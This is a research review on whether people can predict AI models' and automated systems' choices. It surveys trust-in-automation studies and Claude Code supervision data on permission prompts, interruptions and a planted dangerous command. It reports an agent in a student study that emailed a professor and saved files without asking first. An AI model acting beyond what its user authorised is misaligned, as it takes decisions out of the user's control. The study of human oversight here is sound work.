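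Some participants predicted the fresh workers' answers after five rounds and again after twenty. Their first predictions were accurate on average. By the second time, they knew the task much better but were tired. Their second predictions were about 19% lower and less accurate.

Dawes's defence doesn't cover this mistake. To use their own case as evidence about fresh workers, participants should have recalled how they felt when they were fresh, earlier in the same experiment. Instead, they used how they felt when they made their predictions. Workers made a similar error about themselves, overestimating by about 30% how much they would be willing to do once tired.

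The participants got more practice at the task but no feedback on the workers' choices, so their experience is closer to that of a user who makes investment decisions alongside an assistant for months without checking what the assistant would have picked. That user may become a better investor without getting better at predicting the assistant.

### Learning a stranger's taste for risk

People can learn a stranger's decision tendencies by watching them choose. In *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity* (Pan, Mi and colleagues, 2026), students at Peking University chose between keeping a guaranteed sum and gambling for a larger one. They then watched another person make similar choices and predicted that person's decisions. They earned money for correct predictions but were never told which were correct, so they could learn only from watching.

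Each participant watched two people, one cautious and one bold. Both were in fact computer simulations that valued a gamble at

*p* × *r*<sup>α</sup>,

where *p* is the chance of winning, *r* is the prize, and α measures the taste for risk. The cautious one had an α of 0.68 and the bold one 1.87. Faced with a certain 10 or a 50% chance of 20, the cautious one values the certain sum at 4.8 and the gamble at 3.8, and keeps the money. For the bold one the values are 74 and 135, so it gambles.

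Predictions for both strangers became more accurate as each session went on. Of the research on people, this study comes closest to the test needed for users of AI models, because the choices had no correct answer and participants had to say what someone else would do. But the cautious stranger gambled about 25% of the time and the bold one about 75%, so participants could do well just by remembering which one usually played safe. Pan and colleagues also excluded people who predicted no better than chance after watching, along with some who always made the same choice. The results show that people can learn a stranger's taste for risk, but not how many people do.

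Participants themselves also gambled more after watching the bold stranger and less after watching the cautious one, with a larger shift toward caution. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with 61 new participants. In *Contagion of Temporal Discounting Value Preferences in Neurotypical and Autistic Adults*, non-autistic adults also became more patient after learning the preferences of a more patient person. The shift after learning about a more impulsive person was weak in one sample and undetectable in another.

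These shifts make self-projection harder to measure. Suppose someone who takes half of all gambles watches a stranger who takes 75%, and learns to predict that rate correctly. Meanwhile, the person's own rate rises to 65%. A researcher who measured the prediction and the person's own rate only at the end would find them close and might blame self-projection, even though the prediction came from watching the stranger and the person's own tastes had moved towards the stranger's. Pan and colleagues avoided this confusion by measuring each participant's taste for risk before each stranger appeared and again afterwards. A study of people who use one assistant for months would need the same precaution, because some of them might start to choose more like the assistant.

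People can keep projecting their own preferences onto a stranger even while learning about that person. In a 2017 experiment, people who were learning about others' tastes in snacks remained biased toward their own.

### Agreement between spouses can look like insight

Friends and spouses have watched each other choose for years, but they also tend to have a lot in common. If they predict each other accurately, it is therefore hard to tell how much they learned from experience and how much comes from their similarity.

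Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, asked people to predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, the average student at their graduate school, or their own spouse. He calculated how much weight each person should have given their own attitudes, considering what else they knew about the target. Sixty-three percent of those predicting consumers gave their own attitudes too much weight, compared with 16% of those predicting fellow students and 24% of those predicting their spouse. Overall, 65% of participants would have been more accurate if they had relied more on their own attitudes.

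That result seems odd for spouses, who presumably know a great deal about each other. Hoch attributes it to people's difficulty in picking out the other information that mattered and using it consistently. If a woman agrees with her husband on eight questions out of ten, she can get eight right by predicting that he would answer as she does. If she instead predicts that he would differ from her on three of them, and is correct about only one, she gains one right answer but loses two, and ends with seven. Her knowledge of him helps only if she is right more than half the time when she departs from her own view.

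A wife who predicts eight of her husband's ten answers correctly might reasonably feel that she knows him well, but she could have reached that score just by knowing they are alike and projecting her own answers onto him. Her confidence would then be least justified on the two questions where they differ. To test whether she had learned anything about him, a researcher would have to score those two questions separately and test the couple again some years later. Hoch compared predictions about different kinds of people, not short and long marriages, so his figures can't show whether spouses improve with time. They do show that projection can still be a reasonable strategy for predicting a familiar person, at least when that person is similar to the predictor.

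### A closer starting point

Projection works between people because they share so much. Vanberg (2019), in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, gives the example of two tourists who must each choose between two unfamiliar foods. The first finds one dish more appealing and expects the second to feel the same. This is rational if whatever makes the dish appealing to one of them probably affects the other too. In Vanberg's model, one of two options is the more attractive to people in general, and each person leans toward it with probability *p*. The chance that two people lean the same way is then

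*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

If *p* is 80%, two tourists agree 68% of the time, so each tourist's own taste helps predict the other's. The argument depends on both tastes coming from the same source. Members of a group share upbringing, needs and circumstances, and a tired person can even use their own tiredness to understand another tired person.

In experiments by He and colleagues, people projected their own choices about equally onto other people and GPT-4o, but their average forecasts were much closer to other people's choices than to GPT-4o's. A model doesn't get hungry or tired and has no savings to lose, though a user's own choice could still be indirect evidence about a model that had learned to choose as people do.

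A person's initial expectations also affect how many observations they need to forecast well. Suppose someone expects others to give away 25 of 100 tokens and gives that belief the weight of 20 past observations. They then watch a colleague who always gives 30 and a model that always gives 50, five times each. A perfect Bayesian would now expect 26 tokens from the colleague and 30 from the model, errors of 4 and 20 tokens. They would need to see the model choose 105 times in total to predict it within 4 tokens.

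## Do operators learn what automated systems will do?

Pilots, plant operators and drivers relied on automated systems long before people delegated decisions to chatbots. These systems do much the same job every day, so they should be easier to learn than a language model. But nearly all the research on them concerns reliability, and most studies measured people's trust in a system without asking them to predict what it would do.

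### What calibrated trust means

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much may fail to step in, as when the cruise ship Royal Majesty's navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. People who trust a system too little give up its benefits, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers.

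Lee and See add two more standards. Resolution is how well differences in trust reflect differences in capability. A person has poor resolution if they give a trust score of 74 to a detector that is right 60% of the time and 76 to one that is right 90% of the time. Specificity is how much trust depends on the particular function or moment. A driver with high specificity might trust a car to keep its distance on a clear motorway but not in heavy rain.

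A person can have calibrated trust in a system and still be unable to predict what it will do. For example, an operator may know that 30% of alarms are wrong without knowing which ones. Specificity is closer to prediction because it requires knowing when a system will fail as well as how often.

### Operators of a simulated milk plant

*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996), an influential early study, tested how people come to trust a machine they supervise. Six engineering students ran a simulated plant that pasteurised milk. They had to heat the milk to between 70 and 85 °C, and could either set the pump's flow by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. Depending on the session, the pump delivered exactly the flow requested or missed it, either by a constant amount or at random. The display of the flow rate could be wrong in the same ways.

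Operators trusted the pump most when it was exact, less when it had a constant error, and least when it had a random error, which is also the hardest kind to anticipate. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's output. Distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component, but not to independent components.

Operators also monitored the automation less when they trusted it more, which would leave them fewer chances to learn. But people disposed to trust automation don't always monitor it less closely. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation noticed 53% of a system's failures, while low scorers noticed 19%.

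The pasteuriser study provides weaker evidence about prediction. Operators rated how far the pump's behaviour could "be predicted from moment to moment", which measures how predictable the pump seemed, not how accurately they predicted it. At first, their overall trust depended mostly on faith that the pump would cope with future situations. Later it depended on how far they could count on the pump, and only at the end on how predictable it seemed. This order would make sense if operators began by hoping the pump would work and learned how it behaved as they used it.

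Later experiments did not find that order. Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment with two groups of twelve students in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Dependability explained trust best at almost every stage, and predictability never did. Two more experiments in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) also failed to support the original account.

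The repeats also raise doubts about whether trust follows a machine's actual behaviour. In both, only errors in the display significantly lowered overall trust. In the first, trust averaged 75 out of 100 when the display was randomly wrong and 83 when it was right. In the second, a pump that delivered 10% more than requested reduced the average production score from about 90 to 84 but did not significantly reduce trust. With so few operators, Jieun Lee could easily have missed an effect. Still, the results suggest that people may judge a machine by what they can see of it, even when a less visible fault harms their performance more.

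### How much one failure matters

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured 75 adults' trust in an automated aid after each of 40 memory tests. Participants first looked at 150 pictures, then in each test picked which of two pictures they had seen before. The aid then recommended one of the two, and participants gave a final answer. After learning whether that answer was right, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

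| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

In otherwise similar trials, bad advice changed trust about three times as much as good advice. This negativity bias, as researchers call it, need not be a mistake. Under Bayes' rule, someone who expects an aid to be right 80% of the time should revise that estimate four times as much after a failure as after a success. The ratio should be about 2 for someone who expects 70% and 9 for someone who expects 90%. The average reaction was therefore not excessive. Bayes' rule also implies that the changes in trust should differ between the groups, but they did not differ significantly.

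The last rows of the table show a clearer error. When people had been right at first, bad advice lowered their rating of the aid by 5.0 points if they followed it and by 3.7 if they ignored it. The aid had made the same mistake in both cases, so people were judging it partly by whether they themselves ended up right.

After 40 trials, average trust was 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. By Lee and See's standards, the groups showed good resolution, since a 20-point difference in reliability produced a 25-point difference in trust. Their calibration is harder to judge because the scale ran from no trust to complete trust, and a person who rates an aid at 57 may not mean that it will be right 57% of the time. Individual ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 points in the 70% group.

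### Trust can settle at the wrong level

Trust tends to stabilise as people keep using the same system, according to *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020). It does not necessarily settle at the right level. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) had 130 people search drone photographs for threats while doing a second task. An automated detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time helped them over 100 trials. After each trial, they learned whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it.

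The researchers described each person's trust after *s* successes and *f* failures as

(*A* + *vs*) / (*A* + *vs* + *B* + *wf*),

where *A* and *B* represent good and bad expectations at the start, *v* is the weight the person gives a success, and *w* the weight of a failure. With *v* and *w* both equal to 1, this is the Beta-Binomial model that Biswas and colleagues used for beliefs about a multipurpose assistant.

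Ninety-one people adjusted their trust roughly as the formula predicts. Their average weights were 2.21 for a success and 1.88 for a failure, with starting values of about 232 and 128. For someone with these values, the formula gives an initial trust of 64%. If the detector is right 70% of the time, trust reaches 68% after 100 trials and eventually settles at 73%. If it is right 62% of the time, trust is 65% after 100 trials, so even this fairly accurate learner barely distinguishes the two detectors by then.

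Another 25 people, whom Chung and Yang call disbelievers, had average weights of 0.43 for a success and 6.48 for a failure, so one failure counted as much as 15 successes. With their average starting values, trust begins at 18%, falls to 16% after 100 trials with the better detector, and settles at 13%. More experience would make such a person's trust steadier but not more accurate. These calculations use group averages, so they only illustrate the pattern. The remaining 14 people's trust swung too widely for the formula to describe well.

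Disbelievers checked the photographs themselves in 78% of trials, compared with 51% for the first group. They were not significantly better at finding threats, and they lost points on the other task. They also rated their understanding of the detector lower. Checking so often gave them plenty of chances to see the detector succeed, so a lack of evidence can't explain their low trust.

The formula counts successes and failures but ignores their order, though early ones may matter more. Jieun Lee cites an experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which early errors reduced people's trust in an automated aid and their use of it.

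### Giving up on an algorithm

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether people abandon a useful system after seeing it make mistakes. In three of their five studies, participants forecast business students' performance from their applications. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same forecasts. Each participant first saw how the model performed, how a person performed, both or neither, and then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's would determine their pay.

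The model forecast better than people in every study. In the first, its forecasts missed by an average of 23 percentiles, compared with 27 for participants' own forecasts. In the airline studies, its error was about half that of people. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better, and most of those people still chose the human forecasts. The effect persisted when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgement can't fully explain it.

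In the first study, people who had seen the model perform rated their confidence in it lower (2.5 to 2.6 on a five-point scale) than people who had not (3.0 to 3.2). Seeing a person make larger errors than the model did not consistently reduce confidence in that person.

Some of this loss of confidence may have been justified. The researchers had described the model as sophisticated and built by thoughtful analysts, and its typical error of 23 percentiles is large. Participants could have learned correctly that the model was worse than they had expected, and made a mistake only in comparing it with the human. Those who had seen the model perform were about as confident in it as in the human, but most still chose the human.

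People don't necessarily distrust algorithms from the start. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and they treat the reaction to visible errors as a separate finding. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, participants who had not seen the model perform were also more confident in it than in a person. These findings don't show whether people could predict an algorithm's next forecast.

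### What drivers learn about cruise control

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a speed the driver has chosen and slows it to keep a set distance from the car in front. Drivers may not know its limits. Research on how drivers discover these limits comes closer to measuring prediction than research on trust does, because it examines the driver's mental model of the system.

Beggiato's thesis on in-vehicle automation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, provides some of the best evidence that people can learn what an automated system does by using it. In one experiment, 51 people each read one of three descriptions of a system. A realistic description covered all its potential failures, an idealised one mentioned none, and a third was incorrect. The thesis reports that incorrect and incomplete mental models became more realistic with experience.

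The idealised description raised drivers' trust only at first, and trust then fell steadily as they met limits they had not expected. The more a driver had to revise their mental model, the lower their trust and acceptance. Drivers therefore came to understand the system better while trusting it less, so measuring trust alone would not have shown what they learned. Beggiato concludes that drivers need accurate information as well as trial and error to develop stable trust.

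A driver's mental model also seems to matter more than trust in an emergency. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, studied how 26 people responded when the system failed. Some of them already used this kind of cruise control. Among these users, the response depended on their mental model. Trust had no detectable effect, though a study of 26 people could have missed a moderate one. Mental models became more accurate after experience.

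None of these results shows that drivers learn about limits they have not encountered. Seeing a system work well on a clear road does not teach a driver how it will respond to an unusual obstacle. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues warn that many drivers have only a rudimentary mental model of the system and trust it too much.

A driver could use an automated system for a long time without learning about a rare limit. Suppose one limit affects one drive in ten and another affects one in 500. After 20 drives, a driver has an 88% chance of having encountered the first limit but only a 4% chance of having encountered the second. After 500 drives, there is still a 37% chance that the driver has never encountered the second. A careful driver could infer from 500 uneventful drives that failures are rare, but not what kind of situation would cause one.

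Experiments often make failures far more common than this so that participants will see them. In *Designer Driving*, for example, Kazi, Stanton and colleagues had 15 drivers use a simulated cruise control over ten days. Depending on the driver's group, it worked always, half the time or never. Such a design can test whether drivers learn about common failures, but not whether they anticipate a rare one.

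### From a fixed function to open-ended choices

Some of this should carry over to language models. As long as the system stays the same, repeated use can teach people about frequent, visible behaviour, such as GPT-4.1 Nano's tendency to buy the first product it saw.

But a language model's choices can depend on many more features. Muir and Moray's plant had three kinds of pump behaviour and three kinds of display, and operators worked with all nine combinations. If a model's choice depended on ten yes-or-no features of a request, there would be 1,024 combinations. A user who had watched 100 choices would have seen fewer than a tenth of them, and would need to find a general rule to predict the rest. Drivers using cruise control also meet unfamiliar situations, but a manufacturer can describe many of the system's limits in advance because it has only one job.

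Operators in most of these experiments also learned whether the system had been right, whereas a user who lets a model place a bet learns only whether the bet won. This could mislead users. If, as Yang, Schemanske and Searle's results suggest, people trust an aid less when the same mistake turns out badly for them, they may also trust a model less after a lost bet and more after a won one, even if it staked the same amount both times.

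One driving study involved something closer to a decision tendency. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), people rode through simulated intersections in an automated car. Their trust started at about 77, rose while the car consistently drove well, dropped sharply when it drove badly and then recovered. According to Chung and Yang, the car drove badly by braking aggressively instead of smoothly before a stop line. How hard to brake is partly a matter of style, and passengers evidently noticed the difference. But they did not have to predict how the car would brake next, and harsh braking is much easier to notice than an unusually large stake.

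The studies also cover short periods. Renata and Lee, in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, note that research assuming trust converges has typically lasted only hours or days, and that small disturbances might instead lead to different outcomes over long missions. People might learn more over months of use, but they may also watch a system less closely as they come to trust it, as Muir and Moray's operators did. Someone who stops checking a coding agent after its first 50 actions learns only from those 50, however long they use it.

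## Does giving agents more freedom show that users can predict them?

People who use a coding agent repeatedly decide whether to let it act, and the software records each decision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses such records from Claude Code to show how people supervise Claude as they gain experience. Like other usage logs, these records measure delegation but don't include users' predictions of what Claude will do.

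### More freedom and more interruptions

At the time, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action, such as running a command, but they could turn this off. People who had used the tool for fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of their sessions, and people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Users can also interrupt Claude while it works. People with around 10 sessions did so in 5% of turns, where a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. More experienced users did so in about 9% of turns.

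Anthropic suggests that users change their strategy with experience. New users rarely need to interrupt Claude because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic adds that experienced users may have better instincts about when to step in.

The change of strategy could produce both trends even if nobody's instincts improved. A user who approves each action can refuse an unwanted command before it runs. Once that user switches to automatic approval, they can object only by interrupting. They would then interrupt more often even if they objected to the same actions as before.

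An interruption also doesn't show that the user predicted a problem. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. A user who had predicted a wrong step could have prevented it with a better instruction, so some of these corrections probably followed failed predictions. Others may have come from users who recognised early signs of trouble.

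Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have learned to give better instructions, or Claude may have needed less correction.

Which turns people interrupt matters more than how many. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 turns go wrong. A user who interrupts 90 turns at random will stop about 9 of the bad ones. A user who knows Claude's habits might also interrupt 90 turns but stop 60 of the bad ones. Both users interrupt 9% of turns, but only the second has learned to predict which ones are likely to go wrong.

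### Approving almost everything

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. To explain why it would stop showing most users these prompts by default, Anthropic argued that many people approve them by reflex. The percentage alone can't establish that, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of Claude's actions if 97% were acceptable. The figure also leaves out people who avoid the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

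Users approved Claude's plans much less often, rejecting 39% of them. Plans reveal more about decision tendencies than single commands do, because there are often several reasonable ways to do a job. Users would have little reason to reject a plan that matched their own, so the high rejection rate suggests that those who expect Claude to choose as they would are often wrong. However, some may reject a plan only to add a detail.

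An experiment provides better evidence of complacency. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

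These testers evidently weren't reading most prompts closely. But they had no projects of their own to lose in the test environment, and the decline happened within a session, so it may not resemble what happens over months of use. And the experiment tested whether people notice a bad command when they see it, which doesn't require prediction.

### Other explanations for the trends

Users may have learned when to step in, or they may have grown complacent, as operators of other automated systems sometimes do. Other explanations involve no change in how well users understand or watch Claude.

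Automatic approval may be more common among experienced users because cautious users left. Anthropic's comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and it published the results five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, so they were unusually committed users. Suppose that 40 of every 100 new users approve everything automatically in half of their sessions, and the other 60 never do. The overall rate is 20%. If 50 of those 60 then leave, the rate among the remaining 50 is 40%, although nobody has changed their behaviour.

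Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. As tasks get more complex, Claude asks questions more often, users interrupt more often, and approving every step becomes less practical. Among agents other companies had built on Claude, people were involved in at most 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

Some users may have just changed a default setting they found annoying. Claude also improved during the study, so a person's 750th session may have involved a newer model than their first. But improvement probably doesn't fully explain the extra freedom, because Claude's longest turns grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, instead of jumping when Anthropic released a new model.

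Several of these explanations could be true at once. The table lists data that would help to separate them.

| Explanation | What further data should show |
|---|---|
| Users learned when to step in | The same users forecast Claude's actions better over time, and interrupt more of the turns that go wrong but no more of the others |
| Users grew complacent | The same users miss more planted mistakes as the months pass |
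| Users took on harder tasks | The trends disappear when researchers compare equally hard tasks |
| Cautious users left | People who stayed had high approval rates from the start |
| Users changed an annoying setting | Each person's approval rate jumps once and then stays level |
| Claude improved | New and experienced users change their behaviour at the same time |

Anthropic could check most of these by following the same people over time in its existing records. To tell whether users had learned to predict Claude, it would also need users' forecasts of what Claude will do, because people may approve everything either when they can predict Claude or when they have stopped looking.

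Researchers could collect such forecasts in Claude Code when Claude stops to offer the user a choice between approaches, by asking which one Claude would have picked. This is the most common reason Claude stops work by itself, accounting for 35% of those stops. In ordinary use, these pauses may slow learning about Claude's decision tendencies, because the user makes the choice and may never find out what Claude would have done. Users still get plenty of practice with the tool, averaging 20 hours a week according to the study of task expertise that Anthropic published later in 2026.

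### How projection increases delegation

People may even delegate more because they predict badly. He et al. show how this can happen in a mathematical model of someone who must either make a decision or delegate it.

Suppose a person is deciding how much to give to a charity. The right amount depends on how effective the charity is, which takes effort to find out, and on the person's own generosity, which they already know. They can give their usual amount without investigating, investigate and then decide, or let an AI model decide. In the simplest case, the AI model has accurate information about the charity's effectiveness but always gives the amount that would suit the average person.

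Let ω be how far this charity's effectiveness moves the right gift above or below the usual one, and let θ be how far the person's generosity moves it from the average person's. The right gift is then ω + θ, measured from an average gift. The loss from any other gift is the square of its distance from the right one. If ω has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the three options have these expected losses:

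- Giving the usual amount, θ, loses 1.
- Investigating loses only the cost of the effort, *c*.
- Delegating loses θ², because the AI model gives ω.

A person who projects their own generosity onto the AI model expects it to give ω + ρθ, where ρ is the self-projection slope. They therefore expect to lose only

(1 − ρ)² × θ².

Suppose a user's preference is 1.5 from the average and their ρ is 0.4, close to the slopes in most of He and colleagues' tasks. The user expects to lose 0.6² × 1.5², or 0.81, by delegating, but the true loss is 2.25. Giving the usual amount would lose 1, so this user should never delegate, but will whenever investigating would lose more than 0.81.

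Someone with a slightly more unusual preference can do better. When investigating isn't worthwhile, a person whose preference is 1.7 from the average expects to lose 1.04 by delegating, so they give their usual amount instead and lose 1. Someone at 1.6 expects to lose 0.92 by delegating, so they delegate and actually lose 2.56. The cutoff is 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67. Everyone between 1 and 1.67 sometimes delegates, although they never should. If preferences follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, that is about 22% of people.

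Learning to predict the AI model can therefore make a person delegate less. If experience lowered ρ from 0.4 to 0.3 for the user at 1.5, their expected loss would rise to 1.10 and they would stop delegating. This user would seem to have lost trust in usage records, even though they had become better at predicting the model.

Anthropomorphic projection can also make a user worse off when an AI model becomes better aligned. Suppose everyone has the same preferences, but the AI model misses the right gift by the same amount, *b*, every time. A user who anticipates only half of this error expects to lose (0.5*b*)² by delegating. If *b* is 2.1, the expected loss is 1.10 and the user doesn't delegate. If developers reduce *b* to 1.9, the expected loss falls to 0.90, and the user starts delegating whenever investigating would lose them more than 0.90. But the true loss from delegating is 3.61. The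 user is worse off because they now delegate while the AI model's error is still too large to justify it. This can't happen to someone who predicts the AI model correctly or keeps to a fixed rule about when to delegate.

These results depend on assumptions that haven't been tested in practice. Participants in He and colleagues' experiment forecast a chatbot's choices but never decided whether to delegate to it, so the experiment is evidence of projection but not of its effect on delegation. In the theory, a person also can't step in after delegating. Someone using Claude Code can watch the work and interrupt it, which would limit the harm from a wrong forecast if they noticed the problem in time.

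### Giving freedom without making a forecast

People can also give an AI system some freedom when they have no idea what it will do, as long as they limit the harm it could cause. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses this approach with the example of a doctor who doesn't know whether an AI system shares their aims. The doctor decides which facts about patients to give the system, which then advises on whom to treat. Treating a patient who needs it scores 1, and treating one who doesn't scores −1.

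Suppose that 25% of patients need treatment. If the system receives only a fact that separates 1% of patients from the rest, it can help at most 1% of patients and cause at most 1% to get the wrong treatment. With more information, both limits rise equally, up to 25%. A doctor who cares more about the worst case should therefore share nothing, while one who cares more about the best case should share enough for the system to identify everyone who needs treatment.

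The doctor never has to predict what the system will recommend. Similarly, a Claude Code user might approve everything Claude does in a folder of disposable test files because a mistake there wouldn't matter. Over hundreds of sessions, that user might get better at setting up safe places for Claude to work without getting better at predicting what it will do.

Fudenberg and Liang consider a single decision and a system that is either fully aligned or fully hostile. They leave repeated interaction and partial alignment to future work. In the theory by He and colleagues, users don't learn from earlier results either, so neither theory predicts how delegation should change with experience.

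### Students surprised by an agent

An agent's readiness to act without asking is a decision tendency, because when it should ask is partly a matter of taste. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied how people react to this tendency. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that can manage files and send email, for five everyday tasks in a 45-minute session. None had used it before. After each task, they rated the agent on five-point scales.

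In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing the student a draft. Students' trust averaged 3.10 for this task, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the others. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85. All 20 students commented that it had sent the email without asking, including one who acknowledged telling it to send the email once it was written.

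In another task, the agent planned a two-day schedule, and eight students were surprised that it also saved a file to their folder. They had apparently already done the email task, where they saw the agent act without checking with them. Saving a file is a much smaller step than emailing a professor, but their surprise suggests that one example didn't teach them to expect the agent to act without checking in other tasks.

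The students also rated how well they had understood, before the agent acted, what it would do. This comes closer to measuring prediction than Anthropic's usage records do. The average for the scheduling task was 3.75, above the middle of the scale, even though eight of the 20 students were surprised. But students gave the rating after the task, when they already knew what the agent had done, and the researchers had no forecasts to compare it with. The study also covered only one short session, so it can't show whether the students' understanding would have improved with use.

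Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction "delegation regret", meaning discomfort about an action the user wouldn't have authorised, even if the agent did it well. This discomfort could easily be absent from usage records. A log of the scheduling task would show that the agent finished a useful schedule, but not that the saved file came as a surprise.

### Chatbot users over days and weeks

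In longer studies, researchers measured how chatbot users' opinions and behaviour changed, but didn't ask them to predict what the chatbot would do. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, one that had information about them from a survey, or one that had neither.

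With all three chatbots, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. Competence ratings rose by 0.14 points per session and closeness ratings by 0.15. But ratings of how appropriate its responses were didn't change. If people had rated it as more competent because they were seeing better replies, those ratings would probably have risen too. They may instead have grown comfortable with it through familiarity. Feeling close to a chatbot could also make people overestimate how well they can predict it, much as spouses who agree on most things may mistake their similarity for understanding each other.

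The researchers didn't vary how much people used the chatbots, so the daily increases could partly come from people answering the same questions repeatedly. About 10% of participants dropped out, and the main results cover only those who finished.

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied people who already used an AI companion, a chatbot designed for friendship or romance. Participants talked to an unfamiliar chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. Those who rated their own companion highly on a quality tended to rate the new chatbot highly on it too, so they seem to have carried expectations from one to the other.

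Those expectations changed direction during the study. In the first week, people rated the new chatbot's intelligence almost the same as their own companion's. In the second week, they rated it 0.81 points lower on average, and by the fourth week the gap had narrowed to 0.24. Most other ratings followed a similar pattern. The new chatbot used the same model and basic instructions throughout, although it could draw on a growing record of earlier conversations. People's opinions may therefore have changed more than its behaviour did. The number of participants also fell from 110 to 84, and if those who disliked the new chatbot were more likely to leave, average ratings would have recovered even if nobody changed their mind.

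Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, scored people's answers, but the questions were about news. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether headlines with pictures were real or fake. Discussing an item with a chatbot raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. When they then judged new items alone, they were 15 percentage points less accurate in the last session than in the first.

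This experiment gave people little chance to learn when the chatbot would be wrong. Before it began, Rani and colleagues tested the chatbot on 55 news items and removed the six it misclassified. Participants could therefore do well by agreeing with the chatbot every time, so understanding its weaknesses would have given them no advantage.
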